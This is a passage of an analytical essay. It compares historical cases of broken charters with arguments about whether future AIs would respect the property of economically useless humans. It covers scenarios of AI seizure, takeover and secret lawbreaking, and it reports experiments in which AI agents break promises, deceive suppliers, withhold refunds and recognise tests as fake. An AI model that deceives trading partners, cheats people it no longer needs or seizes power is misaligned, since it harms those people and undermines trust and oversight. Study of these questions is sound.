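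It was also unclear whether Charles had broken any promise. *The City of London's Plea to the Quo Warranto*, printed in 1682, argued that London could not forfeit its liberties through its officers' misconduct, because Acts of Parliament had confirmed them. *The Case of the Charter of London Stated* (1683) discussed whether a corporation could forfeit its existence at all. Another pamphlet of 1682, *The Forfeitures of London's Charter*, recounted how kings since Henry III had seized the charter and how the city had recovered it. There was therefore no general agreement on what would count as breaking the charter. The pamphlets' long titles describe a dispute about London, and none mentions a risk to other towns.

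James, who succeeded Charles in 1685, turned against the Tories. He wanted a Parliament that would lift the legal restrictions on Catholics, but most Tories opposed this. Charles's new charters had generally let the Crown dismiss borough officers, and James used that power against the Tories, who had gained from the charters. At Reading he removed twenty-four Tory aldermen. Meanwhile he courted Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, with an Indulgence that suspended the penal laws against them and against Catholics. James was trying the same strategy as Charles with the victims and beneficiaries reversed, much as leaders in the laboratory switched victims.

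This time it failed. Of the twenty-four men James appointed at Reading, twenty-three declared against the Indulgence, and he dismissed them too. Yarmouth had three different sets of magistrates within a few days, all hostile to the court. In 1688 leading Whigs and Tories invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene, and James fled after William landed with an army.

By the time the Tories acted in 1688, James had injured them directly, so they were no longer onlookers. Earlier, as onlookers, they had let Charles take charters for years. This fits poorly with the general view, under which the attack on London should have alarmed them. They may have judged correctly that Charles would not turn on them, but failed to allow for his successor. Either way, the Tories did not protect the Whig boroughs when the boroughs needed it. Charles called no Parliament after March 1681, so he had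 little need of the Whigs.

Religion explains much of the reaction to James. The men he promoted at Reading had just gained from his interference with the borough, so they probably opposed him because of his religious policy, not because he had wronged their predecessors. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, uses data on 750 members of the Restoration Parliament to trace how coalitions formed and broke apart over three recurring disputes. He thinks the revolution's main achievement was a solid coalition of elites with fairly settled views on all three. This fits Weingast's idea that the two parties had to agree, but they agreed on much more than the safety of charters.

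Resistance by his subjects may not have removed James. Greif and Rubin, in *Endogenous Political Legitimacy*, point out that Parliament had no army in 1688 and could not credibly threaten to raise one. William brought his own army. English support made his invasion much easier, but without the invasion the two parties might have agreed that James had gone too far and still been unable to stop him.

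After the revolution, Parliament reversed the judgment against London in the *Statute of William and Mary, confirming the Privileges of the Corporation*, which also confirmed the rights of officers who had lawfully held their posts when the court gave judgment. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed abuses by the Crown that affected subjects generally, so it comes closer to the universal standard that Hadfield and Weingast have in mind.

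### Massachusetts in 1774

The American colonies reacted much faster. In the spring of 1774 Parliament closed Boston's port as punishment for the destruction of a cargo of tea. On 20 May it passed the Massachusetts Government Act, which rewrote the colony's 1691 charter. The elected assembly had chosen the governor's 28-member council each year, and the act gave that choice to the Crown. According to the Journal of the American Revolution's *When Some Americans First Lost Their Constitution* (2026), the act also let the governor appoint and remove lower-court judges, justices of the peace and other officers without the council's consent.

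Delegates from twelve colonies met in Philadelphia on 5 September as the First Continental Congress. They resolved unanimously that all the colonies should keep contributing to Boston's relief as long as it was needed (*The Fall of 1774 in Boston*, Journal of the American Revolution, 2023). In October they agreed to boycott British trade, with local committees to enforce the boycott. Eleven of the twelve delegations came from colonies whose governments Parliament had not altered, so this looks like a clear case of onlookers reacting to a broken charter.

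The order of events makes it less clear that the other colonies were reacting to the broken charter. News that Parliament had closed the port reached Boston on 10 May. Two days later, according to *The First Continental Congress*, a history of the episode, Boston's committee of correspondence, which exchanged political letters with other towns and colonies, met the committees of eight other towns. Together they wrote to every province, asking whether the other colonies would consider Boston as suffering for the common cause. The *Boston Gazette* did not report until 6 June that Parliament was considering the charter act. *The Massachusetts Government Act*, published by Our American Revolution, notes that opposition across the colonies was under way before Parliament passed the act.

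Some onlookers said they felt threatened. On 27 May, members of Virginia's dissolved House of Burgesses declared that an attack on one colony to force it to pay arbitrary taxes was an attack on all British America and endangered everyone's rights. Boston issued similar warnings. One such appeal, quoted by the website FUXED, told the other colonies that the attack was "doubtless designed for every other colony" that would not submit. The Virginians' declaration is much stronger evidence, because Boston was the injured party and wanted help. However, the Virginians were writing about the port and taxation, before they could have known that the charter act had passed.

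The charter act seems to have alarmed more people. Boston 1775's *Better Regulating the Government of the Province of the Massachuset's Bay* (2024) describes people in other colonies wondering whether Parliament might amend their charters too. The act's clearest effect was inside Massachusetts, where it angered small inland towns that had given Boston's merchants only tepid support over import duties. But the act had changed those towns' own government, so they were no longer onlookers.

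The reaction extended beyond the colonies whose governments were most like the one Massachusetts had lost. Virginia's council already consisted of Crown appointees, much like the new arrangement in Massachusetts, yet Virginia reacted early. A narrow version of partial reputation would predict the most alarm in Connecticut and Rhode Island, whose charters gave them elected governments. Virginia's reaction suggests that colonists placed Massachusetts in a broader category that included every colony Parliament claimed the power to tax.

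Parliament may have wanted other subjects to react when it changed the Massachusetts charter. Our American Revolution's *The Coercive Acts* interprets the change as a deliberate lesson for every colony "from Ireland to Barbados". Charles II had attacked his opponents and rewarded his friends, so a Tory borough could believe that loyalty made it safe. But a colony could not accept Parliament's lesson without giving up its own claims.

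### Other reasons the colonies joined

The other colonies also had their own grievances. Macmillan's *Understanding the American Promise* lists the Quebec Act, which gave Ohio to a Catholic province, among the causes of alarm. It adds that fearful governors in half a dozen colonies increased the sense of urgency by dismissing their assemblies. Colonists who had argued against British taxes for a decade also shared a view of what Parliament could not rightfully do. That view worked like the agreed line in Weingast's model, although no charter covering all the colonies had drawn it.

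The committees of correspondence let the colonies tell one another what they would do, like the messages in the laboratory, but the colonies did not agree at once. The Massachusetts Historical Society reports that responses to Boston's first boycott plan varied widely, and some colonists feared where it would lead. Alarm also did not always lead to participation. *The Coercive Acts* describes public dismay in the Caribbean too, but no Caribbean colony sent delegates to Philadelphia. Georgia, which wanted British help against the Creek, didn't send any either.

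Some onlookers stood to gain from the port's closure, because Boston's trade could move elsewhere. In June, merchants and other residents of nearby Salem told the governor that they would not build their fortunes on their neighbours' ruin. This is a rare record of people refusing to profit from someone else's injury, though it was one town's public statement and Salem was itself in Massachusetts.

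American delegates met in Philadelphia less than four months after the first news, while the English parties took about seven years to combine. The Tories received offices and had recently fought the victims over the succession. Most colonies received little or nothing, already shared a quarrel with Parliament, and had committees that could organise a response. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Because many colonists already distrusted Parliament, 1774 is also a poor test of whether the breach itself changed anyone's trust.

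### Charters that others did not defend

Historians remember these two cases because a revolution followed each. Many other broken charters provoked no wider response. Most of the 50 boroughs in Charles's campaign are examples, since other towns did not combine to save them. His government also had the first charter of Massachusetts annulled in 1684, and the other colonies did not unite to defend it. The German merchants in Bruges were in a similar position before they organised. Acemoglu and colleagues, whom Cason and Mui cite, give Mobutu in the Congo as a modern example of a ruler who enriched himself by dividing his subjects.

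As with alliances, rulers may spare the charters they expect others to defend, so the reaction of onlookers protects a charter only if the ruler foresees it. Charles had reason to expect the Tories to accept his attack on the boroughs, and they did. Parliament hoped to isolate Boston but misjudged how the other colonies would react, and their anger came too late to save the Massachusetts charter.

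## Whether AIs would keep promises to people they no longer need

The American colonists could refuse to trade with Britain, and the English parties could help an invader. People may have no such leverage if AIs come to do all the useful work. They would live on rents, dividends and pensions, and would depend on AIs to honour the claims of owners who could do nothing for them. Most writers on the subject treat whether AIs would do so as a question of property, since a secure property right works like a standing promise not to take what someone owns.

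### One law for people and AIs

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who will not rob them. Hanson argued that if the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people would not need to care much what else the robots wanted.

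That leaves open why robots would keep people under their law. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), which cites Hanson's piece as a forerunner, Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages, own property and make contracts, so that they come to rely on the same system as people. If some AIs then seized everything people owned, he argues, every other AI would have to wonder whether it was next. Even an AI that felt safe would lose, because others would work and invest less, leaving less to buy.

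Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because seizing all Alaskan property would destroy confidence that anyone's property is safe.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, questioned this when he interviewed Assadi in episode 48 (February 2026). Filan said that other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans, and that property rights are useful because they let productive people get on with their work. Idle people would not be in the same position as the AIs that owned property alongside them. Assadi's argument therefore depends on AIs thinking that they too may become useless one day, like the onlookers who expect to become dispensable.

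Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to align, meaning companies will be able to make them want what their makers want. Such AIs might hand over their wages willingly and would need no other restraint. He thinks the values of later AIs will drift, and he wants property rights to protect people when that happens.

### An argument that needs human labour

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) would also let AIs own property, make contracts and sue over injuries, but they rely on trade to keep the peace. They have in mind partly misaligned AIs, whose goals overlap imperfectly with people's, as Salib said in an earlier interview (AXRP's *44*, 2025).

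In one model, people and AIs can each attack or leave the other alone. A side that attacks an unprepared opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Contracts add a third option, a small exchange worth 3 to each side, which they can repeat for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

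This calculation ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein think would in general only increase the number of exchanges required. That is true only if the discount factor from one exchange to the next is at least 0.9994. Below that, no number of exchanges would be enough. At 0.99, for example, even an endless series is worth only 300. But exchanges may be frequent enough to meet this threshold. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, that would take about 176 exchanges a year, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts.

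Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a more important limit to the argument. If people had nothing left to offer, AIs would do best to seize their resources at once. They therefore try to show that human labour could stay valuable even after AIs are better at every task. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead.

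Whether AIs would hire people for the same reason depends on what AIs are short of. If they are short of computer chips, they might pay people to maintain their machines, since people do not need chips to live. If they are short of energy, which people do need, they would rather do the work themselves and keep the energy. Salib and Goldstein give reasons why people might remain useful for a long time, but their account offers no protection to people who are no longer useful, which Assadi's argument is meant to provide.

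### The farmer and the hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that argument in "Won't AIs need the rule of law?", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that nobody calls a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. They argue that AIs could likewise rob people and respect one another's property without contradiction. Two AIs can agree on what each of them owns without also agreeing that people own most of the Earth.

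They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They cannot say when or how the human residents would take over, but they confidently predict that the mice would end up with little or no real power. They suggest that laws cannot for long give ownership to those who cannot defend it.

This is an extreme form of partial reputation. If some AIs robbed people, other AIs would learn no more about their own safety than a farmer's neighbours learn about theirs from how he treats his hens. The comparison fails if AIs expect to end up in the position people are in now, because farmers don't expect to end up in the position of their hens. Several other disagreements also bear on how AIs would react.

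### One dominant AI or many

Both sides agree that a single AI able to do everything for itself would have no onlookers to worry about. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate. They think several AIs might merge, or jointly build a successor to represent all their goals. They also count copies working towards the same end as one AI. A million copies of one model might therefore provide no more restraint than a single machine. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce partly because easy coordination among copies could remove the incentives their argument relies on.

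Assadi thinks AIs will probably enter the economy gradually because their skills are so uneven. He gave the example of models that could solve olympiad mathematics but struggled to book a flight. In January 2026 he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software, at 5–10%. His estimate depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the answer is more than one and slows down if it is less. Based on recent history, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it was more than one, but he expected lower returns in an explosion because there would be no time to build many more chips.

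In the AXRP interview, he put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. His main remaining worry was a sudden takeover by one AI or one tightly coordinated group.

Having many AIs creates a different danger. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that property rights are hard to restore once violated. If the chances are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 200 AIs would do so, and at least one of 1,000 almost certainly would. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought AIs might police one another to protect the system. They would have to care enough about people's property to spend resources on policing.

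### Whether weaker AIs expect to become obsolete

Assadi asked Filan to imagine people alongside three kinds of AI: weak, medium and strong. If the stronger kinds robbed people, the weak AIs would see that they were now the weakest group. Filan replied that the others could cut off only those who do nothing useful and spare the weak AIs, which still work. Assadi answered that the weak AIs will also stop being useful one day, and by then they will have savings, so a rule that allows robbing the useless would be bad for them too.

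This requires AI progress to continue after people have stopped working. Filan thought that plausible, but could imagine AIs eventually reaching a physical limit. Assadi replied that changes in fashion or business organisation might still make an AI obsolete. Weak AIs might also expect upgrades to keep them useful, but Assadi asked why people could not have upgrades too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because their makers can design them for it.

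How much an AI has saved also matters. An AI that spends its wages as it earns them, or expects its makers to delete it before it becomes obsolete, loses little if others take retirees' savings.

Filan then gave Assadi a harder case, in which the strongest AIs, which will never become obsolete, do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40%, and people do none. Assadi thought a seizure might still provoke something like a general strike by the weaker AIs, or at least make them more expensive to employ.

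Suppose the year's work is worth 100. The weaker AIs do 40 of it, all for the strong ones, which pay them 20 and so gain 20 from the arrangement. People do no work but collect 5 a year from their property. The strong AIs could take this 5 for themselves, so they gain by the seizure unless at least a quarter of the weaker AIs stop working for good. The required strike grows with what people own:

| People's yearly income from property | Share of weaker AIs that must stop work for good |
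|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 100% |
| 30 | no strike is large enough |

Assadi expects AIs to earn more than people and eventually to own most property. People would then be poorer relative to AIs, but AIs would also have less to gain by robbing them. The most dangerous time for people would therefore be just after they stopped working, while they still owned a great deal.

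A strike does not have to be permanent to deter the strong AIs. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking 5 a year from next year onwards is worth 45 to them today. They lose 20 a year in a complete strike, so it would have to last three years. Weaker AIs might not hold out that long if the strong ones controlled their electricity.

They could instead keep working and ask for higher wages. Suppose they earn 20 and save half, and the seizure convinces them that they have a one in three chance of losing their savings. They would have to save 15 instead of 10 to expect the same amount later. If they could get the extra 5 from the strong AIs, the raise would cancel the gain from robbing people. If they thought the chance was only 20%, they would ask for 2.5 more, and the seizure would still be profitable.

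Filan also objected that the strong AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. In the example, if the copies did the same work for no wages, the strong AIs would get 40 from it instead of 20, plus the 5 from people. They would then do better to rob everyone at once, as a ruler may when breaking one promise would lose him all his partners.

Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so weaker AIs facing seizure might destroy their own data centre. They would have to threaten to destroy 62.5% of the computers to make the attack unprofitable. He also thought small models would remain better suited to simple, repetitive work, so the strong AIs would have to build new ones. If the copies were only half as productive at this work, threatening to destroy a quarter of the computers would be enough.

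The weaker AIs can therefore protect people in this case, but only if they are hard to replace and can act together. Assadi's argument depends less on AIs acting together when the strong AIs are also rivals who fear one another, because each then has its own reason to want property to be safe.

### Whether people are an obvious group to rob

If AIs robbed people for being human, other AIs might not be alarmed, even weaker ones that expect to become obsolete. No AI can become human, so a rule against robbing AIs could protect all of them without protecting people. Assadi doubts that AIs would settle on such a rule. He argues that most natural ways of dividing the world do not lead to war, and that future coalitions may include both people and AIs or set some AIs against others.

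Assadi also thinks that a large difference in sophistication need not exclude the weaker party from trade. A man selling ice cream on a beach may not understand how Amazon runs its business, but Amazon does not rob him. Assadi argues that people do not trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them. If they could, they might pay ants to clean pipes. AIs can already talk to people. But the ice cream seller still works for his living, and a state stands ready to protect him from Amazon, so his safety is little evidence of how idle people would fare if only AIs could protect them.

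In the AXRP interview, Filan's best objection was that if fear of a bad precedent protected the weak, people would spare pigs so that future AIs would spare people. Assadi answered that pigs do not respect a rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about setting an example for AIs. Filan replied that people who work on AI risk have thought about it and most of them still are not vegetarians, and Assadi said that perhaps he should become one again.

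AIs might instead draw the line at some ability that people lack, such as simulating a business partner to find out whether it would cheat them. Filan thought it would be a strange coincidence if people already had every important ability for coordinating with others. But some useful AIs might also lack the new ability, which would put them on the same side of the line as people. A line between humans and AIs would alarm other AIs less, so the AIs doing the seizing would have a reason to choose it if they wanted to avoid a reaction.

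The weaker AIs would not have to believe the strong ones. They might suspect that the strong AIs robbed people because people were useless and defenceless, as they themselves could one day be. Suppose they see a 50% chance of becoming obsolete while they still have savings, and a 60% chance that the strong AIs rob whoever is useless. They then see a 30% chance of being robbed, just below the one-in-three chance that would cancel the gain in the 60/40 case.

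How people treat AIs beforehand might also matter. Assadi argues that denying AIs rights would give them a common cause against people, and he compares this to slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate massacres. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, makes a similar argument about training and monitoring, that AIs will not voluntarily preserve norms people have used to suppress them. On both accounts, AIs would distinguish more sharply between themselves and people if people had made that distinction first.

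### Reading minds instead of records

Merchants had to judge a king by his conduct, but AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would let an AI check directly whether another is likely to steal from it. If inspection proved too hard, AIs might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or two AIs might oversee the building of a third that both trusted. People would probably lack the skill to tell an honest design from a fraudulent one, so they could not take part.

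If AIs could inspect one another accurately, they would have much less reason to judge each other by broken promises. In the earlier Bayes example, a breach lowered onlookers' trust from 60% to about 13%. Suppose other AIs then inspected the promise-breaker with a test that 99% of reliable AIs and 1% of opportunists pass. If the promise-breaker passed, their trust would rise to about 94%, so the breach would hardly matter. If the test were one that 80% of reliable AIs and 20% of opportunists pass, trust would recover only to about 38%.

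Assadi doubts that inspection will be so accurate, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. Human researchers have made some progress at reading neural networks. Sekatskaya describes work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who decoded part of the internal activity of Claude models and found that some had recognised a test scenario as fake before writing anything. Reading such a thought is still much easier than proving that an AI will keep every future promise when it may be trying to deceive its inspectors.

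Letting AIs inspect one another could also help people. An AI willing to rob anyone who became useless would alarm the other AIs before it had robbed anybody. To win their trust, it might have to change itself so that it spared the useless. Whether this protected people would depend on whether the other AIs insisted on a rule for everyone or only for AIs. If the rule covered only AIs, an AI could prove that it would never rob another AI and lose nothing by robbing people.

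### Taking a little at a time

The argument so far concerns AIs seizing everything people own. Filan asked whether they might take only part of it, as conquerors often have. Assadi accepted that this can be economically rational and gave the example of Thomas Jefferson's plan for American Indian land. Jefferson wanted to persuade American Indians to adopt modern farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to obtain the rest through partly forced sales. Assadi distinguished calling the plan rational from calling it just. He also expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose property, but he thinks this is very different from human extinction.

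AIs could do the same through taxes. If people paid 5% of their wealth each year and spent everything it earned, they would have about 36% left after twenty years. Salib and Goldstein, discussing the reverse case in which people tax AIs, note that few governments tax foreign companies or non-citizens enough to make their property rights worthless, because this would destroy the gains from dealing with them. Idle people would not have that protection, because taxing them would not disrupt any useful work.

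Other AIs' reactions to a tax that hurt people would depend on who else might have to pay it. A tax on everyone who lives off savings would also fall on obsolete AIs, so weaker AIs would have reason to oppose it. A tax on farmland or housing might apply equally to all owners but take almost everything from people, who need food and homes. Hanson's shared law would permit such a tax, and an AI with no farmland could see it ruin people without fearing that it would be ruined too.

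A threat of violence would not help people much either. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would win half the time. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both could do better by dividing the resources peacefully. But if AIs would win 99% of the time and war would destroy only 1%, they could expect about 98% from fighting, and threatening to resist would let people keep at most about 2%. People might keep more if they could destroy something the AIs valued, and Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would do this automatically after a takeover.

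AIs might also take property in secret, and other AIs could not stop dealing with a thief they had not identified. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would do better to buy them legally than to risk deactivation by stealing. Steven Byrnes replied that such an AI would still look for profitable ways to break the law in secret, such as releasing a pandemic, even with a 40% chance of being caught. If it doubled its wealth when undetected and lost everything when caught, it would average 1.2 times its original wealth.

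### War Communism, the Cherokees and Tasmania

Assadi's first historical example in support of his case is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry, took produce from peasants and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP interview, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60% of their people. He acknowledges in the essay that the First World War and the civil war had also devastated the economy.

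These figures show what can happen when a government robs people who are still producing. The state was taking the peasants' own grain, so they did not have to infer from someone else's loss that it was unsafe. If AIs took the shares and land of people who did no work, the victims would have no work to stop, so output would fall only if the AIs that had lost nothing became afraid. A better test would be a government that robbed only idle owners. Edward I's expulsion of the Jews comes closer to that, and Parliament paid him for it.

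Assadi also notes that conquerors seldom took everything. The Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles, and the Mongols gave up a plan to turn northern China into pasture after an adviser persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead. But the conquerors spared both groups because they were useful. The Aztec royals, by Assadi's own account, made Mexico easier to govern, and the Chinese paid taxes.

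The Cherokees are a more relevant case. They had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and they had treaties with the United States, but in the 1830s Andrew Jackson's administration took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational, because tribes further west then had less reason to negotiate and the wars against them became more costly. Other groups did lose trust in the government, but the tribes that reacted were in the same position as the Cherokees. Assadi mentions no white Americans who began to fear for their own farms. Jackson also wasn't deterred by the prospect of losing other groups' trust, and as Filan observed, it would have been hard for the United States to police its own president.

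Periods of rapid change may be especially dangerous for established owners. A commenter on Simon Lermen's January 2026 post *on owning galaxies* recalled that barbarian lords replaced Roman patricians and that industrial capitalists replaced the aristocracy. The second example is weaker evidence that owners have their property taken, since an aristocrat can lose political power and keep his estate.

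Assadi concedes that the colonisation of Tasmania was the most plausible case he knew of in which taking everything was clearly rational for the colonisers. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by the time Europeans arrived around 1800, its small population had lost many of its tools and skills. The Europeans killed many of the inhabitants and moved the survivors to a penal colony. In his account, the Tasmanians had no central authority that the settlers could negotiate with.

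He gives two reasons why people might fare better with AIs than the Tasmanians did with the Europeans. The Europeans were far more capable than the Tasmanians from their first meeting, whereas AIs are developing gradually. The Tasmanians also never shared a property system with the Europeans, as people might with AIs. Filan points out that the gap in ability between people and AIs will presumably become that large at some point, and then only the shared property system would protect people. The Cherokees came closer to sharing such a system than the Tasmanians had, but they still lost their land.

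## How AI agents behave when others can learn of a broken promise

Assadi and Filan had to argue from how people have treated other people and from the example of pigs. Researchers can also observe current AI agents, which are programs that let a language model such as GPT or Claude act on its own. In several recent experiments, these agents give, trade and make promises, and some of the experiments vary how much strangers can learn about the agents' conduct.

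### Helping someone who cannot return the favour

The closest test of how agents treat a partner they do not need is a donation game that Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave to eight language models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In each round, one agent can give up a small amount so that another gains a larger one. The two never meet again, so the recipient can do nothing for the donor. In the next round the donor becomes a recipient, and a new partner decides whether to help it.

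When news of a refusal could not spread, six of the eight models never gave. The other two, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave 36% and 8% of the time. When each recipient could post a public message about the donor, the models gave between 60% and 100% of the time, and five of them gave at least 94% of the time. Each model's figures are averages over five runs.

Suppose a giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. An agent that refuses to give keeps 1 now, but misses out on 5 in the next round if its new partner punishes refusals. Giving is then worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.2. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, followed this logic fairly closely. They mostly refused when the game had a known last round, even if recipients could post messages.

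This is good evidence that letting strangers learn how a donor behaved can protect a recipient the donor will never need. But the donor had promised nothing, so the game does not test promise-keeping. The recipient was also useful to the other agents, because it would later decide whether to help them. A retired person who has nothing to offer any AI would be in a weaker position. No known experiment measures how onlookers respond when an agent breaks a promise to someone who is of no further use to anyone.

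Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *CoopEval*. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four games where each player gains by cheating but all do better if nobody cheats. They scored the agents' earnings on a scale from 0%, if everyone cheats, to 100%, if everyone cooperates, and ran each combination of models three times.

| What agents know about their partners | Average earnings |
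|---|---|
| One meeting, no record | 7% |
| Same partner every round | 59% |
| New partner every round, with a record of its last three rounds | 32% |
| The same, plus what its earlier partners had done to others | 23% |

The margins of error are wide, and the difference between the last two figures may be due to chance. Still, agents cooperated much more when the partner they cheated could retaliate than when only strangers could. Bilateral reputation therefore worked better than a record open to others, which is what a party that cannot retaliate has to rely on.

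The two studies' results may differ because a list of past actions does not show agents how to judge those actions. In Zhu and colleagues' study, recipients could praise or criticise a donor in words. When the researchers replaced these messages with a 0 or 1 and did not say which was good, giving dropped sharply. Agents seem to need a shared standard for judging actions as well as the facts, as Weingast's citizens do. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different games and mostly different models.

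### Agents that learn to promise less

Two experiments test promises directly. In one, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played one-round games that left no record. They departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. However, the experimenters had chosen the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not made themselves.

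In a second experiment, the agents made their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick into groups of five to play ten rounds of six games. They ran 20 trials for each of 126 combinations. After every round, each agent saw what the others had announced and done, and rated how much it trusted them.

In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive dish that the others help pay for. In groups that mixed Claude with GPT-5.2, about 90% of agents at first announced a cheap dish and then ordered an expensive one. By the fourth round, they all announced expensive dishes and ordered them. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although they treated one another no better. They kept their word by promising less, as states do when they sign only limited alliances.

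Breaking one's word also did not always hurt anyone. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in the same game, mostly by announcing an expensive dish and ordering a cheap one. When a single Llama agent joined four Claude agents, it had the full record of their conduct but kept ordering cheap dishes when they said they would do the same. It earned almost nothing, while they earned 2.62 a round.

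These results fit partial reputation better than general reputation. In groups where every agent ran on the same model, Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another, and Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Someone who saw only one of these games would have predicted behavior in the others badly. But everyone who saw a breach was playing in the same group, so the experiment had no outside observers.

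### Customers, suppliers and rivals

Businesses deal with many parties at once, and a customer who has already paid may never come back. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played both the sellers and the buyers in a simulated market. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality product advertised honestly and $6 on a poor one advertised as high-quality. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could then leave public ratings.

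Over five runs in which these ratings were the only check on cheating, sellers misdescribed about 13% of the products they sold. Every seller planned to cheat near the end, when ratings would no longer matter. In another version, sellers could put down an $8 deposit on a product sold as high-quality, and a deceived buyer could pay $1 to claim the deposit. A seller who cheated and forfeited the deposit lost $2 overall, so cheating paid only if fewer than a quarter of buyers made a claim. The share of misdescribed products fell to about 3%.

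The deposit compensates a buyer whether or not anyone else cares. It did little good when the researchers told sellers that a price war was squeezing their profits. Lei and colleagues did not run the market without ratings, so their results show how much deposits added but not how much difference the ratings made. Tewolde and colleagues likewise found that agents earned more, at 80%, when they could sign contracts with binding payments than when they had only records of each other's conduct.

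Longer simulations give more varied examples of broken promises. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on the money in its account. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". Inc. puts the refund at $3.50. The customer had little to offer the business, so this is a small example of the problem dispensable parties face.

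Agents also broke promises to parties they might still need. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. These truces were mostly about keeping prices high, so customers may have gained when Claude broke them. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes six solo runs of each model and four competitive games between them. All three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 misled them about terms they had already agreed to, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

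These cases show that models will break promises for profit when told to make money. To find out whether reputation would restrain them, researchers would have to compare runs where other customers and suppliers hear about each broken promise with runs where they do not.

### Many copies with one character

A company can run thousands of copies of one model at the same time. The copies start with the same dispositions, so if one breaks a promise, anyone who learns of it has reason to trust all the others less.

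*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models groups such as firms and professions. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge the member by what the group has done. Tirole showed that new members can suffer for their predecessors' misconduct long after the predecessors have left. Outsiders have even more reason to judge copies of an AI model together, because the copies have a trait in common, while the members of Tirole's groups need only share a history.

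Whether the risk of being found out protects a creditor depends on whose losses the copies of an AI agent care about. Suppose ten copies each have one partner worth 90, and one copy can gain 100 by cheating an old creditor. If all ten partners hear of it and cut their business by a fifth, the copies lose 180 in total, but the one that cheated loses only 18. A copy that cares about what all ten earn will therefore pay the creditor, while one that cares only about its own earnings will cheat, and the other nine will lose 162 between them.

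A pooled record can also hide how copies treat people they do not need. Suppose the copies make 1,000 promises, 50 of them to such people, and break only those 50. They have kept 95% of their promises, the same share as the reliable rulers in the Bayes example. Onlookers will notice the pattern only if they sort the promises by how useful each recipient was to the copies.

New versions of a model can behave differently from old ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still sometimes fixed prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that deceptive negotiation had returned in a later Claude model. Someone who judged all Claude models by one version would therefore have been wrong about the next, much as lenders can misjudge a country after a change of government.

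### Agents that change their names

An AI agent may be able to leave its record behind by opening a new account, which a king cannot easily do. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the early internet. People can still cooperate if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a good record. A cheat who takes a new name then faces that treatment again.

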